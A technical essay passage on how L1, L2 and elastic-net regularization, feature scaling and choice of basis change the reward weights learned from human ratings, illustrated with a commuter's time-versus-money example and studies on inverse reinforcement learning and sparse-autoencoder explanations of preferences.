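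By contrast, the L1 penalty is the same whether W is divided between copies or placed entirely on one, provided that no copy gets a weight of the opposite sign. Adding copies therefore leaves the total weight unchanged, and in the dollar basis the commuter's answer still gives money zero weight. But the division between copies is arbitrary. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, prove more generally that a strictly convex penalty such as L2 always gives identical features equal weights, while under L1 every such split of the total between them is equally good.

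In practice, a program has to return one particular split. According to the *Lasso vs. Ridge* slides, which split it returns depends on the geometry of the data, the optimization method and settings such as the starting point, though the choice seems random.

If the copies differ slightly in scale, the arbitrariness disappears, but the result is no more meaningful. Suppose the analyst records time saved twice, once from the timetable and once from a phone app whose clock runs 1% fast. The bundle saves 2 blocks by the timetable and 2.02 by the app. Using the timetable alone gives an L1 penalty of 5, and using the app alone gives 10/2.02 ≈ 4.95. Under L1, the app's feature gets all the weight and the timetable's gets none, because of a 1% error in a clock. Under L2, the app's weight is 1% larger than the timetable's.

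As long as the app and the timetable agree up to this factor, the predicted choices are the same whichever of them has the weight. The predictions can differ when the two disagree, for instance on a day when the trains run late and the app records the delay but the timetable does not. Which one has the weight also matters to someone reading the weights, who would see a zero next to "time saved according to the timetable".

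Exact copies are rare in real data, but close ones are common, and the lasso treats them much like exact copies. Zou and Hastie note that the lasso tends to keep only one feature from a highly correlated group, and that it picks that feature arbitrarily. Their main example is gene expression, where a dataset may have thousands of genes and fewer than 100 samples. Genes in the same biological pathway tend to vary together, and a biologist wants to see the whole group. In the slides' simulation, five features all have a true weight of 0.2, and the fourth and fifth are strongly correlated. As λ increases, L1 drops the fifth feature early, while L2 gives the fourth and fifth similar weights.

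### What the elastic net does with copies

Zou and Hastie's remedy is the elastic net, which adds the two penalties together:

λ₁ × (sum of absolute weights) + λ₂ × (sum of squared weights)

The L1 part can still set weights to zero. The L2 part makes the penalty strictly convex, so identical features get equal weights, and the whole group tends to enter or leave the model together. For features that are nearly identical, Zou and Hastie give a bound. If two standardized features have correlation ρ and weights of the same sign, the difference between their weights, divided by the sum of the absolute ratings, is at most

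√(2(1 − ρ)) / λ₂

For a correlation of 0.99 the numerator is about 0.14, and for 0.9999 it is about 0.014. (Because the two penalties together shrink the weights twice, Zou and Hastie then multiply all the weights by 1 + λ₂. This doesn't affect their proportions.)

The elastic net settles how to divide the credit among copies, but the total still depends on how many copies there are. For the commuter, let λ₁ and λ₂ be equal and both tiny. With k copies of the money feature, the penalty is proportional to

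w₁ + W + w₁² + W²/k

Substituting W = 10 − 2w₁ and minimizing gives W = 9k/(4 + k). With one, four and sixteen copies, money now gets a total of 1.8, 4.5 and 7.2 points per dollar, nine-tenths of the L2 figures. If λ₁ is r times λ₂, the 9 in this formula becomes 10 − r. Once λ₁ is at least ten times λ₂, money gets no weight however many times the analyst lists it, and the result is the same as under L1.

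The balance between the L1 and L2 parts therefore matters, and readers can learn little about it from the method's name. In the point-mass experiments of Mehrdad and colleagues, the elastic net's coefficient is 0.000001 on the absolute change in a weight and 0.005 on the squared change. The L2 part is therefore larger for any single weight that changes by more than 0.0002. The penalty in those experiments probably acted mostly as an L2 penalty, which is sensitive to both the scale of features and the number of copies.

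### Standardization

The usual advice is to standardize each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation in the data. *Anomalies in Ridge Regression* (Jensen and Ramirez, 2010) traces the practice to a 1963 paper by Donald Marquardt, who scaled the parameters this way for convenience in a numerical algorithm. It then spread through the ridge regression literature.

Many researchers now standardize features so that they can interpret the coefficients. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) uses a lasso on features of a model's reasoning to predict whether its answer will be correct. It standardizes the features first, on the grounds that the size of each coefficient then "directly reflects the relative importance of features".

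For preference data, the feature differences between two options need to be divided by their standard deviation without subtracting the mean. Otherwise, two options with identical measurements would appear to differ. *DSArena* (2026), which analyses 2,038 human comparisons of data analyses by AI agents, scales its feature differences (in logarithms) this way. It fits its regressions without a penalty, so the scaling affects only the units of the results.

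Standardization removes the dependence on units. If the analyst counts quarters instead of dollars, the values and their standard deviation are both four times as large, so their ratio stays the same. Sardy, in *On the practice of rescaling covariates*, proves this for a broad class of penalties. But standardizing, like any other rescaling, changes the penalty on the original weights, and the new penalty may or may not be a good one.

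Suppose the commuter's records contain only the usual train and the bundle. Time saved is then either 0 or 2 blocks, and money saved is either 0 or 1 dollar, so the standard deviation of time is exactly twice that of money. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation therefore has the same effect as counting money in half-dollars. L2 gives (2.5, 5), but L1 gives no unique answer, because every split from (5, 0) to (0, 10) ties. The same happens whenever two features are perfectly correlated, since standardization makes them identical except possibly in sign.

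The analyst might instead take the standard deviations from a longer list of trips on the network, including many that the commuter never rated. Suppose the standard deviation of time on this list is 2 blocks. If fares vary little and the standard deviation of money is $0.50, the L2 answer is (1, 8) and the L1 answer is (0, 10), exactly as with quarters. If fares vary a lot and the standard deviation is $4, the L2 and L1 answers are about (4.7, 0.6) and (5, 0). The commuter, the ratings and the possible rewards are the same in both cases, and only the cost of other people's trips differs. Jensen and Ramirez similarly complain that a limit on the standardized weights, converted back to the original units, depends on the "typically irrelevant lengths" of the columns of data.

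Standardization also does nothing about copies, since each copy has the same standard deviation as the original. It can even create them. Suppose the commuter's dollar consists of fifty cents off the fare and fifty cents off parking, which always go together, and the analyst lists the two as separate features. Without standardization, the bundle's features are (2, 0.5, 0.5), and L2 assigns about 1.1 of the 10 points to money, down from 2. With standardization, each part becomes a copy of the standardized money feature, and money's share rises from 5 points to 6.7. (People have their own tendency to give an attribute more weight when a questionnaire splits it up.)

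Sardy agrees that features should be rescaled but rejects dividing them by their standard deviations. He would instead divide each feature by a number inversely proportional to the standard error of its unpenalized weight, so that all the unpenalized weights have equal variances. The two methods are equivalent when the features are uncorrelated.

One of Sardy's examples, recovering a curve from noisy points, shows how standardization can do harm when the features already share a unit. Each feature represents a possible jump in the curve, equal to 1 before the jump and 0 after it, and its weight is the size of the jump. Features for jumps near either end are almost constant, so their standard deviations are small. Dividing by these makes the penalty on those jumps small, and the fitted curve becomes too wiggly near the ends. In a simulation, standardization gave a squared error 30% higher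 than Sardy's scaling, which treats all the jumps alike.

Sardy's method still leaves the commuter's weights dependent on the choice of units. The standard errors are not defined when the data leave a direction undetermined, which is also when the penalty matters most. For this case, Sardy suggests using a generalized inverse (a substitute for the inverse of a matrix that has none). Applied to the bundle, this gives L2 weights of about (4.7, 0.6) if the analyst counts dollars and, after conversion, (0.3, 9.4) if the analyst counts quarters.

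### Features that are present or absent

Many reward features are binary, such as whether a trip includes a seat or whether a car leaves its lane. *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* (Larsson and Wallin, 2025) shows with data and theory that the choice of scaling matters a good deal for these features.

Larsson and Wallin first fitted a lasso to four public datasets, once after standardization and once after max-abs scaling, which divides each feature by its largest absolute value. Two of the datasets consist entirely of yes/no features, which max-abs scaling leaves unchanged. They set λ by cross-validation on half of each dataset and report weights for the other half, converted back to the original units. The table lists the five largest weights under standardization and the weights of the same features under max-abs scaling.

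| Dataset | Outcome | Standardized | Max-abs |
|---|---|---|---|
| housing (506 observations, 13 features) | Boston house values | 2.8, −1.4, −0.99, −0.63, 0.27 | 3.1, −0.78, −0.34, −0.68, 0 |
| a1a (1,605 observations, 123 features) | income above $50,000 | 0.54, −0.39, 0.33, 0.31, 0.18 | 0.54, −0.51, 0.52, 0.32, 0.23 |
| triazines (186 observations, 60 features) | how well a compound inhibits an enzyme | 0.17, 0.071, 0.069, 0.029, 0.028 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
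| w1a (2,477 observations, 300 features) | category of a web page | 1.8, 1.8, 1.8, 1.7, 1.4 | 0, 0.78, 0.63, 0, 0.08 |

In the triazines data, the five features that look most important after standardization all have zero weight after max-abs scaling. Some of the differences in the table could come from the λ that cross-validation picked rather than from the relative scales of the features. But the order in which features enter the model as λ decreases also depends on the scaling, especially for triazines and w1a, and the choice of λ cannot explain that.

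Analysts often make this choice without knowing it. The popular lasso package glmnet standardizes features by default, while the documentation for scikit-learn, also widely used, recommends leaving yes/no features unscaled when most of the entries in the data are zero. Comparing prediction error doesn't always show which scaling to use. On an electricity load dataset, Larsson and Wallin could reach a low error across the full range of scalings they tried.

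Their theory explains where the differences come from. Let q be the fraction of cases in which a feature is present. Its variance is v = q(1 − q), which is 0.25 for a feature present in half the cases and 0.0099 for one present in 1%. Suppose that there are n ratings without noise, that the features are uncorrelated, and that the analyst centres the feature and divides it by s. If the true weight w* is positive and large enough to survive the penalty, the elastic net estimate, converted back to the original units, simplifies to

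ŵ = (n·w* − λ₁s/v) / (n + λ₂s²/v)

(Here the misfit is half the sum of squared errors, and the penalty is λ₁ times the sum of absolute weights plus λ₂/2 times the sum of squares.)

For the lasso, λ₂ is zero, and the estimate falls short of the true weight by λ₁s/(nv). This shortfall is the same for rare and common features only if s is proportional to v, so the analyst has to divide each feature by its variance. For ridge regression, λ₁ is zero, and the estimate depends on the feature's frequency unless s² is proportional to v, which means dividing by the standard deviation. The elastic net uses both penalties, so it would need both conditions at once, and no single divisor can satisfy them for features of different frequencies. Larsson and Wallin instead leave the features unscaled and multiply both the L1 and L2 penalties on each weight by v.

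Larsson and Wallin do not discuss reward learning, but the formula applies to it directly. Suppose a commuter rates 10,000 trips, and an analyst standardizes the features and fits a lasso with λ₁ = 1,000. Half of the trips include a seat, and 1% leave the commuter stranded after the last train. Standardization means that s = √v, so the lasso keeps a feature only if its true effect is larger than

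λ₁ / (n√v)

For the seat, √v is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.2 points. For being stranded, √v is about 0.0995 and the threshold is 1.0 points, so the rare feature must have an effect about five times as large to get a nonzero weight. If being stranded has an effect of −0.9 points, its learned weight is zero, while a seat with an effect of 0.3 points gets a positive weight. If the effects are 2 points for a seat and −2 for being stranded, the learned weights are 1.8 and −1.0. Without scaling, the rare feature would need an effect 25 times as large as the common one. The ratio of five does not depend on n or λ₁. It also holds approximately for pairwise preferences under the Bradley–Terry model if the effects are small and the feature occurs independently in the two options.

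A reasonable argument for the higher threshold is that, with noisy ratings, the standard error of an unpenalized weight is proportional to 1/√(nv), so it too is about five times as large for the rare feature. A lasso on standardized features therefore requires equally strong evidence for each feature. That's a sensible way to avoid false discoveries, but a weight may be zero because the commuter was seldom stranded, even if they minded it.

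Dividing by the variance gives all yes/no features the same threshold in points, but it makes the estimates noisier. Larsson and Wallin simulated 500 observations with 1,000 yes/no features. The first 20 features had a true weight of 1, and their frequencies rose from 50% to 99%. (A feature present in 99% of cases has the same variance as one present in 1%.) Without scaling, the estimate for the 99% feature was consistently zero. With stronger scaling, it was not always zero, but it varied much more between runs. In another simulation, variance scaling found more of the true features but also selected more false ones.

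They also turned the 13 features of the Boston housing data into yes/no features and compared the order in which the features entered the lasso model with the size of their unpenalized weights. The rank correlation was 0.73 with variance scaling, 0.57 with standardization and 0.50 without scaling. The design of this comparison somewhat favours variance scaling, because an unpenalized weight measures the effect of switching a feature on, regardless of how often the feature is on in the data.

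Rewards that mix yes/no features with continuous ones raise a further problem, since the analyst has to decide how large a change in a continuous feature is comparable to the presence of a yes/no feature. Larsson and Wallin use two standard deviations, following the statistician Andrew Gelman, but they stress that the number should come from knowledge of the subject where possible. Standardizing every feature before fitting a lasso implicitly sets the number at 2 standard deviations for a yes/no feature present in half the cases, and at about 10 for one present in 1%. If the standard deviation of time saved is 20 minutes, having a seat (present in half the cases) is then treated as comparable to 40 minutes, and being stranded (present in 1%) as comparable to 200.

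## Mixing features and what counts as sparse

An analyst can also combine features. For example, transport planners often add time and money together to get a single cost for a trip. Mixing features changes which rewards count as sparse, so it matters for any claim that people care about only a few things.

### Mixing time and money

Suppose the analyst replaces the commuter's two features with their sum, φ₁ + φ₂, and their difference, φ₁ − φ₂. The bundle of two ten-minute blocks and one dollar scores 3 on the sum and 1 on the difference. If the new weights are u₁ and u₂, the rating of 10 points requires

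3u₁ + u₂ = 10

The smallest L2 weights are proportional to (3, 1), and (3, 1) fits, so it is the solution. A block of time adds 1 to both the sum and the difference, so it earns 3 + 1 = 4 points. A dollar adds 1 to the sum and subtracts 1 from the difference, so it earns 3 − 1 = 2 points. The answer in the old features is still (4, 2), because taking the sum and difference only rotates and reflects the space and multiplies every length by √2.

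The analyst can explain the rating with a weight of 3.33 on the sum or 10 on the difference. L1 regularization puts all the weight on the sum because the smaller weight has a smaller penalty. A ten-minute block and a dollar are then worth 3.33 points each, so the weights on the old features change from (5, 0) to (3.33, 3.33). The commuter who seemed to care only about time now seems to value ten minutes and a dollar equally.

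Each of these answers is sparse only in its own basis. In terms of the sum and difference, (5, 0) becomes (2.5, 2.5), with an L1 size of 5, compared with 3.33 for the answer chosen in that basis. In terms of time and money, that answer becomes (3.33, 3.33), with an L1 size of 6.67, compared with 5 for (5, 0). The L1 penalty on the sum and difference weights equals the larger of |w₁| and |w₂|, where w₁ and w₂ are the weights on time and money. This maximum is lowest here when the two weights are equal, so the penalty produces equal weights on time and money instead of setting one to zero.

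L2 is guaranteed to give the same reward function only if the new features are at right angles and equally scaled. If the analyst keeps time and replaces money with the sum, the bundle's features become (2, 3), and the weights with the smallest L2 norm are about (1.54, 2.31). A block counts towards both features, so it is worth 3.85 points, while a dollar counts only towards the sum and is worth 2.31. In terms of the old weights on time and money, w₁ and w₂, the penalty is (w₁ − w₂)² + w₂², which pulls the two weights together. If the analyst instead keeps money and replaces time with the sum, the bundle's features are (1, 3), and L2 makes a block worth 3 points and a dollar worth 4.

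| Features listed | Bundle's features | L2 answer (per block, per dollar) | L1 answer (per block, per dollar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, money | (2, 1) | (4, 2) | (5, 0) |
| Sum, difference | (3, 1) | (4, 2) | (3.33, 3.33) |
| Time, sum | (2, 3) | (3.85, 2.31) | (3.33, 3.33) |
| Money, sum | (1, 3) | (3, 4) | (3.33, 3.33) |

The L2 answer in the last row predicts that the commuter would prefer a ticket a dollar cheaper over a train ten minutes faster. The other L2 answers predict the opposite.

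Standardization doesn't help, and it can undo the protection that L2 gives against rotations. If the records contain only the usual train and the bundle, every standardized feature takes the same two values, apart from a constant shift, so L2 splits the 10 points evenly between whichever two features are on the list. With time and money as the features, the weights are 2.5 points per block and 5 per dollar. With the sum and the difference, the weights are 5/3 = 1.67 points per unit of the sum and 5/1 = 5 per unit of the difference. That amounts to 1.67 + 5 = 6.67 points per block and 1.67 − 5 = −3.33 per dollar, so the commuter appears to dislike saving money.

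The mixtures an analyst would use have assumptions built into them. Adding ten-minute blocks to dollars treats each block as worth one dollar, which values time at $6 an hour. An analyst who valued time at $18 an hour would use 3φ₁ + φ₂, on which the bundle scores 7. If this feature is listed with either time or money, L1 gives it all the weight, which is equivalent to weights of about (4.29, 1.43) on time and money. The commuter then seems to value time at exactly $18 an hour, but that figure came from the analyst.

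### Any reward can have a single nonzero weight

The earlier construction made any data-consistent reward the smallest by choosing other features that score zero on the observed option. Under L1, scaling can achieve the same result. If a reward r* fits the data, we can replace one of the features it uses with r* multiplied by a constant c, and leave the other features unchanged. A weight of 1/c on the new feature then reproduces r*.

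With one rated option, L1 gives all the weight to the feature with the largest absolute score on that option, so a large enough c guarantees that L1 chooses only r*. With several options, the rating-weighted sum s from the earlier proof replaces the single option. Unless all the ratings are zero, every weight vector that fits the data gives s the same positive score, V, and the new feature scores cV on s. Once cV exceeds the absolute scores of all the other features on s, no weight vector with an L1 size below 1/c can give s a score of V, and the only one of size 1/c that does puts all its weight on r*.

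For example, the weights (0.5, 9) describe a commuter who cares almost entirely about money. If the features are 0.5φ₁ + 9φ₂ and φ₂, the bundle scores 10 on the first and 1 on the second. L1 then selects only the first, with a weight of 1.

Re-expressing the features can also give any nonzero reward a nonzero weight on every feature. With k features, the same reward can therefore have anywhere from 1 to k nonzero weights, depending on which features are used. For example, a commuter could care about one thing when the features are time and money but two things when the features are their sum and difference, even though the commuter would make the same choices. The claim that people care about few things depends on a particular list of features, and it can be informative only if there is some reason to use that list.

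### What a good basis buys

The main reason not to use a method that ignores the axes is that it can need far more data when few of the listed features matter, as Ng's result described earlier shows.

Ng studies classification, where each example has n features between −1 and 1 and a yes/no label (for preference data, which option the person chose). Ng assumes that some good predictor uses only r of the n features, with weights no larger than K. The method fits logistic regression under a series of limits on the L1 norm of the weights (0, 1, 2, 4 and so on) and keeps the model that predicts best on held-out data. Ng proves that this method will probably predict almost as well as the good predictor if the number of examples is proportional to log n times a polynomial in r, K and the precision required.

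The logarithm comes from the shape of the L1 diamond. In n dimensions the diamond has 2n corners, each putting all the weight on one feature. Any weight vector inside the diamond is a weighted average of corners, and averaging a modest number m of them gives nearly the same predictions. m depends on the size of the diamond and the precision required, but not on n. There are at most (2n)ᵐ ways to pick m corners, and the data needed to choose among these candidates grows with the logarithm of their number, which is at most m log(2n). Doubling the number of irrelevant features therefore adds only a little to the data required.

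For methods whose predictions don't change when the features are rotated, Ng's proof turns a reward into a feature, much as in the construction above. For any method, some linear rule in n features takes a number of examples at least proportional to n to learn. Ng rotates the features so that this rule's direction becomes the first axis. The label then depends only on whether the first feature exceeds a threshold, which should be easy to learn. But a rotation-invariant method makes the same predictions as before, so it makes the same errors and needs just as many examples. Besides L2-penalized logistic regression, Ng's list of such methods includes most support vector machines and neural networks trained by backpropagation from a rotationally symmetric random start.

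L1 can also have an advantage when more than one feature is relevant. In further simulations by Ng, either three features were relevant, or all were relevant but each weight was half the size of the one before. L1 again did better than L2 when there were many features, with both 100 and 200 training examples. In every simulation, though, the true weights were sparse or nearly sparse in the listed features.

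The corners also explain why the advantage disappears when the true rule is an even mixture of many features. A rule with a weight of 10 on one feature has an L1 size of 10. A rule with the same L2 length spread evenly over 1,000 features has weights of about 0.32 and an L1 size of about 316. The number of corners needed grows with the square of the L1 size, so the second rule needs 1,000 times as many, which cancels the saving from having n appear only in a logarithm.

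Data can partly settle whether the true weights are sparse in a given basis. If L1 predicts new choices much better in one basis than in a rotated version of it, that is evidence that the true weights are sparse in the first basis. The test works only in directions that the data cover. For example, the commuter's weights (5, 0) and (3.33, 3.33) predict the bundle's rating equally well, so holding out some ratings of the same bundle would not separate them. Ng's guarantee also covers only prediction, so L1 may give nonzero weights to different features from the ones in the good predictor.

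Knowing the task can give good grounds for choosing one feature set over another. Zhu and colleagues test their method on a game in which a snake chases a reward around a 48-by-48 grid, with one square rewarded at a time. With one on/off feature per square, the true reward at any moment has one nonzero weight out of 2,304, so an L1 penalty suits it well. If the reward instead fell off smoothly with distance from a target, nearly all of those weights would be nonzero, but a feature set that included distance would need only one nonzero weight.

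### Sparse explanations of human preferences

Such grounds are harder to find when a program learns the features. Several recent studies use a sparse autoencoder to explain people's preferences between chatbot responses. This network decomposes a language model's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active for any given text. The set of features, called a dictionary, depends on the training text, the number of features allowed, how many may be active at once, and the random starting point. Changing the dictionary usually changes the span too, so it is a bigger change than a re-expression.

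The autoencoder makes the features sparse, meaning that few are active in each text. This does not guarantee that a person's preferences are sparse, meaning that few features have nonzero weights in the reward.

*Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* makes a claim of the second kind. Across six datasets, five to ten concepts, each described in words, capture much of what text embeddings (lists of numbers representing a text's meaning) can predict about people's choices. To find the concepts, the method starts with an autoencoder's "feature basis" and selects the features that predict preferences.

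Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) develop this approach on seven datasets in *What's in My Human Feedback?*. They train an autoencoder to represent the difference between the embeddings of two responses with 32 features, about four of which are active for any pair. A language model describes each feature in words. Logistic regression then estimates how each feature affects the chance that people prefer a response, controlling for the difference in length. On average, the features achieve 67% of the improvement over chance that a fine-tuned reward model achieves, and 84% of what the full embeddings achieve. The share relative to the reward model ranges from 93% on LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots, to 30% on HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness.

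These are good results for so short a list, and the descriptions are informative. On LMArena, for instance, refusing a request lowers a response's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points. But the length of the list depends on how many features the researchers allow. When Movva and colleagues allowed 128 features instead of 32 on the Community Alignment dataset, the number of distinct features with reliable descriptions rose from 24 to 72. Averaged over all seven datasets, allowing more features did not improve predictions of preferences. Movva and colleagues regard most of the extra features as redundant, but call the choice of size "a judgment call".

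Two results support their basis better than its brevity does. First, they replaced the autoencoder with principal components, which rotate the embedding differences to line up with the directions of greatest variance, and kept the top 32. A language model could reliably describe an average of 4.9 of these, compared with 19.6 of the autoencoder's 32 features. Second, 60% of the explanations that annotators wrote for their choices matched at least one of the autoencoder's active features, against 33% for randomly chosen inactive ones. Both results suggest that the autoencoder's features are closer to the terms in which people describe their reasons. But they don't show that another dictionary with equally clear descriptions would give the same account of what people prefer.

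Movva and colleagues compare dictionaries from two random seeds and from two embedding models, using HH-RLHF. They match each feature to the one with the most similar description in the other dictionary, and they consider the pairs they show very similar. They compare only descriptions, not preference weights, and some of the matches are loose. For example, one pairs a feature for withholding instructions for a harmful or rude act with a feature for answering briefly and without specifics. Annotators on this dataset disfavour responses that go along with violent or illegal requests, as well as responses that deflect, so the first feature could have a positive weight and the second a negative one.

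Even a clearly described feature can combine distinct properties. On Community Alignment, emphasizing environmental sustainability lowers a response's predicted win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the users had asked. The feature therefore combines mentioning sustainability with straying from the question, much as the commuter's bundle combines time with money. Sustainability might get a quite different weight if the list had a separate feature for staying on topic.

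In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) build the dictionary into the reward model itself. They compute the reward as a weighted sum of autoencoder features and interpret the weights one at a time. A feature described as "ethical considerations" has a weight of +0.000706, and one for harmful actions and advice has a weight of −0.000877. Texts that activate the first feature include a warning about asking for sensitive information by email, but also a stock closing line inviting further questions, so the positive weight rewards both.

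Zhang and colleagues compare dictionaries by their scores on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models. Their model scores 73.6, compared with 71.5 if the autoencoder learns from individual tokens (words or parts of words) instead of the ends of sentences, and 68.4 if the encoder starts from random values. A trained dictionary improves the score, but these scores don't measure whether ethical considerations would keep a positive weight in a different dictionary.

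Accuracy may be a poor guide for choosing a dictionary. In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) select the 256 autoencoder directions whose activity differs most between preferred and rejected responses, and train a small network on them to predict preferences. The table gives the network's accuracy with three kinds of input, using the language model Gemma-2-9B.

| Input | SafeRLHF (safety) | Red-Teaming (adversarial prompts) | TruthfulQA (truthfulness) |
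|---|---|---|---|
| Selected autoencoder directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| The model's full internal representation | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

The selected directions are only 1.4 to 2.9 points better than random ones, and nobody would claim that random directions list what people care about. The full representation does as well as the selected directions or slightly better. Liu and colleagues also chose the layer and the number of directions by accuracy.

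The dictionaries themselves may not be stable either. The subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states that functional behaviour "does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility", meaning that an autoencoder can work well without its features reappearing in another one. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) adds that these methods learn the features separately from the reward, so the features need not be relevant to preferences at all. (Its own alternative learns the two together.)

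A more direct check would be to train a second autoencoder, refit the preference weights, and compare the two rewards on the same responses. These should include combinations that were rare in the original data, such as answers that discuss sustainability because the user asked about it. Rewards based on the two autoencoders could predict the original choices equally well and still differ on these combinations, as (5, 0) and (3.33, 3.33) do for a cheaper ticket on the same slow train.

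## What the choice of basis does to learned behaviour

Suppose the transport authority offers a trip that takes ten minutes longer than usual and costs a dollar less. Its features are (−1, 1), and the commuter has never faced a choice like it. The table shows the trip's value under five of the weight vectors from the previous sections, all of which give the bundle its 10 points.

| Weights (per block, per dollar) | Penalty and features | Value of the trade | Recommended trip |
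|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | L2, money in dollars | −2 | usual train |
| (5, 0) | L1, money in dollars | −5 | usual train |
| (1, 8) | L2, money in quarters | +7 | slower, cheaper trip |
| (0, 10) | L1, money in quarters | +10 | slower, cheaper trip |
| (3.33, 3.33) | L1, sum and difference | 0 | either |

All weights consistent with the data satisfy w₂ = 10 − 2w₁, so the trade is worth w₂ − w₁ = 10 − 3w₁. The right choice depends on whether the commuter values a block of time at more than 3.33 points, and the data contain no information about that.

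If a program that books tickets for the commuter has learned the weights (0, 10) when the true weights are (5, 0), every slower trip it books loses the commuter 5 points. Larger trades lose more. For example, the program would give up an hour to save six dollars, scoring the trip at +60 when it is worth −30 to the commuter. The program makes no mistakes on the options in the original data.

### Matching the expert's feature totals

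Abbeel and Ng's guarantee holds even if the learned weights are wrong, because it depends only on a policy's expected feature totals, μ(π). Suppose that the learned policy's totals lie within ε of the expert's totals, μ_E, and that the true weights are w*. Then

|w*·μ(π) − w*·μ_E| ≤ ‖w*‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε‖w*‖

where ‖ ‖ is L2 length. The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that a dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths. Abbeel and Ng's assumption that the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1 also keeps their L2 length at or below 1, so the learned policy's performance is within ε of the expert's. The bound holds for every weight vector with an L2 length of at most 1, so the program does not have to know which one is true. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still teaches the result in this form.

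If the match is exact, the basis doesn't matter in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations. When μ(π) = μ_E, it follows that Aμ(π) = Aμ_E for every A, so the policy earns exactly what the expert earns under every reward in the span. But a program usually has to estimate the expert's totals from a limited number of demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng prove that

2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

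demonstrations are enough to succeed with probability 1 − δ, where k is the number of features. With five features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 5,300. In their grid-world experiments, a few demonstrations were enough to approach the expert's performance.

Their driving simulator shows how little matching reveals about the weights. One of the authors drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm imitated all five. For the style that avoids collisions and prefers the right lane, the learned lane weights were:

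| Off-road left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.0439 | 0.0077 | 0.0078 | 0.0318 | −0.0035 |

These weights sum to zero, apart from rounding, and so do the lane weights for the other four styles. The car is always in exactly one of the five positions, so adding the same number to all five weights changes the value of every policy by the same amount. That number is therefore undetermined, and the L2 bound fixes it by making the weights sum to zero.

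That choice doesn't affect any drive in the simulator, but it would affect a program that could end the drive early. With the weights above, each moment in the right lane adds to the reward. If an analyst had instead made the right lane the reference category and left out its feature, driving there would add nothing, and the program would lose less reward by ending the drive early.

### The scaling objection

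Neu and Szepesvári back their objection that the method needs the correct feature scales with a counterexample that has two features. The expert's totals are 0 and T, where T is positive, and the learned policy's totals are −ε and T, so the policy is within the tolerance. (The paper prints the policy's second total as 0, but the algebra requires T.) The true weights are equal. Neu and Szepesvári then multiply the two features in the true reward by λ₁ and λ₂. The policy's performance, as a fraction of the expert's, becomes

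1 − (λ₁/λ₂)(ε/T)

With T = 10 and ε = 0.1, the policy achieves 99% of the expert's performance if λ₁ = λ₂, 0% if λ₁ is 100 times λ₂, and −900% if λ₁ is 1,000 times λ₂.

The counterexample changes the true reward while the learned policy stays the same. This amounts to varying the true weights relative to the basis in which the algorithm measured its tolerance, and it doesn't contradict the guarantee. In the last case, true weights of length 1 would be about (1, 0.001). The expert then earns 0.01 and the policy earns −0.09, so the loss is 0.1, which is exactly ε. The guarantee limits the absolute loss, whereas Neu and Szepesvári want the loss to be small relative to what the expert earns. Their complaint is reasonable, because a guarantee of losing at most 0.1 is of little use when there is only 0.01 to earn.

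An analyst faces the same problem when choosing units. Suppose the program stops once its totals are within 0.1 of the commuter's, and a dollar is worth 2 points. If the program counts money in ten-dollar bills, it can stop a dollar short, and the commuter loses 2 points. If it counts cents, it has to get within a tenth of a cent. The bound ε‖w*‖ reflects this, since the true weight on money is 20 for a ten-dollar bill but only 0.02 for a cent.

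Neu and Szepesvári (2008) extend the warning to other methods in *Training Parsers by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They compare five algorithms and write that Abbeel and Ng's can produce "wildly differing reward functions (and policies)" depending on the scaling. They also apply the warning to two of the others, but exempt two that compare probability distributions instead of feature totals. One of these compares the learned policy's action probabilities with the expert's, and the other, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, compares distributions over whole sequences of events. The exemption is right about what these two algorithms minimize, because re-expressing the features does not change which distributions are available. But if several rewards produce the same distribution, the basis can still affect which one the program returns.

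### The grid-world experiment

Neu and Szepesvári also tested the effect of re-expression directly. They used a 10-by-10 grid where an agent tries to move in one of four directions and succeeds 70% of the time. The reward was a weighted sum of five essentially random features, with true weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Each program learned from ten 100-step demonstrations by an optimal expert.

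The experiment compared four methods. One was maximum margin, which is Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. The other three adjust the weights so that the resulting policy's action probabilities come close to the expert's. Plain gradients uses ordinary gradient descent, RPROP adapts its step size, and natural gradients corrects each step for the choice of parameters.

To re-express the features, Neu and Szepesvári multiplied them by a random invertible matrix with entries between 0 and 1, which keeps the true reward in the span. In a separate test, they added random noise of up to half of each feature's maximum in either direction, which generally changes the span as well as the basis. The table gives the mean error, with the deviation between runs in brackets. The error is the squared difference between the learned and the expert's action probabilities, weighted by how often the expert visits each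 state.

| Method | Original features | Re-expressed features | Features with noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 0.0473 (0.1476) | 0.0702 (0.0228) | 0.2473 (0.3007) |
| Plain gradients | 0.0011 (0.0068) | 0.0256 (0.0237) | 0.1377 (0.3428) |
| RPROP | 0.0130 (0.0134) | 0.0110 (0.0076) | 0.0197 (0.0179) |
| Natural gradients | 0.0051 (0.0010) | 0 (0) | 0.0163 (0.0165) |

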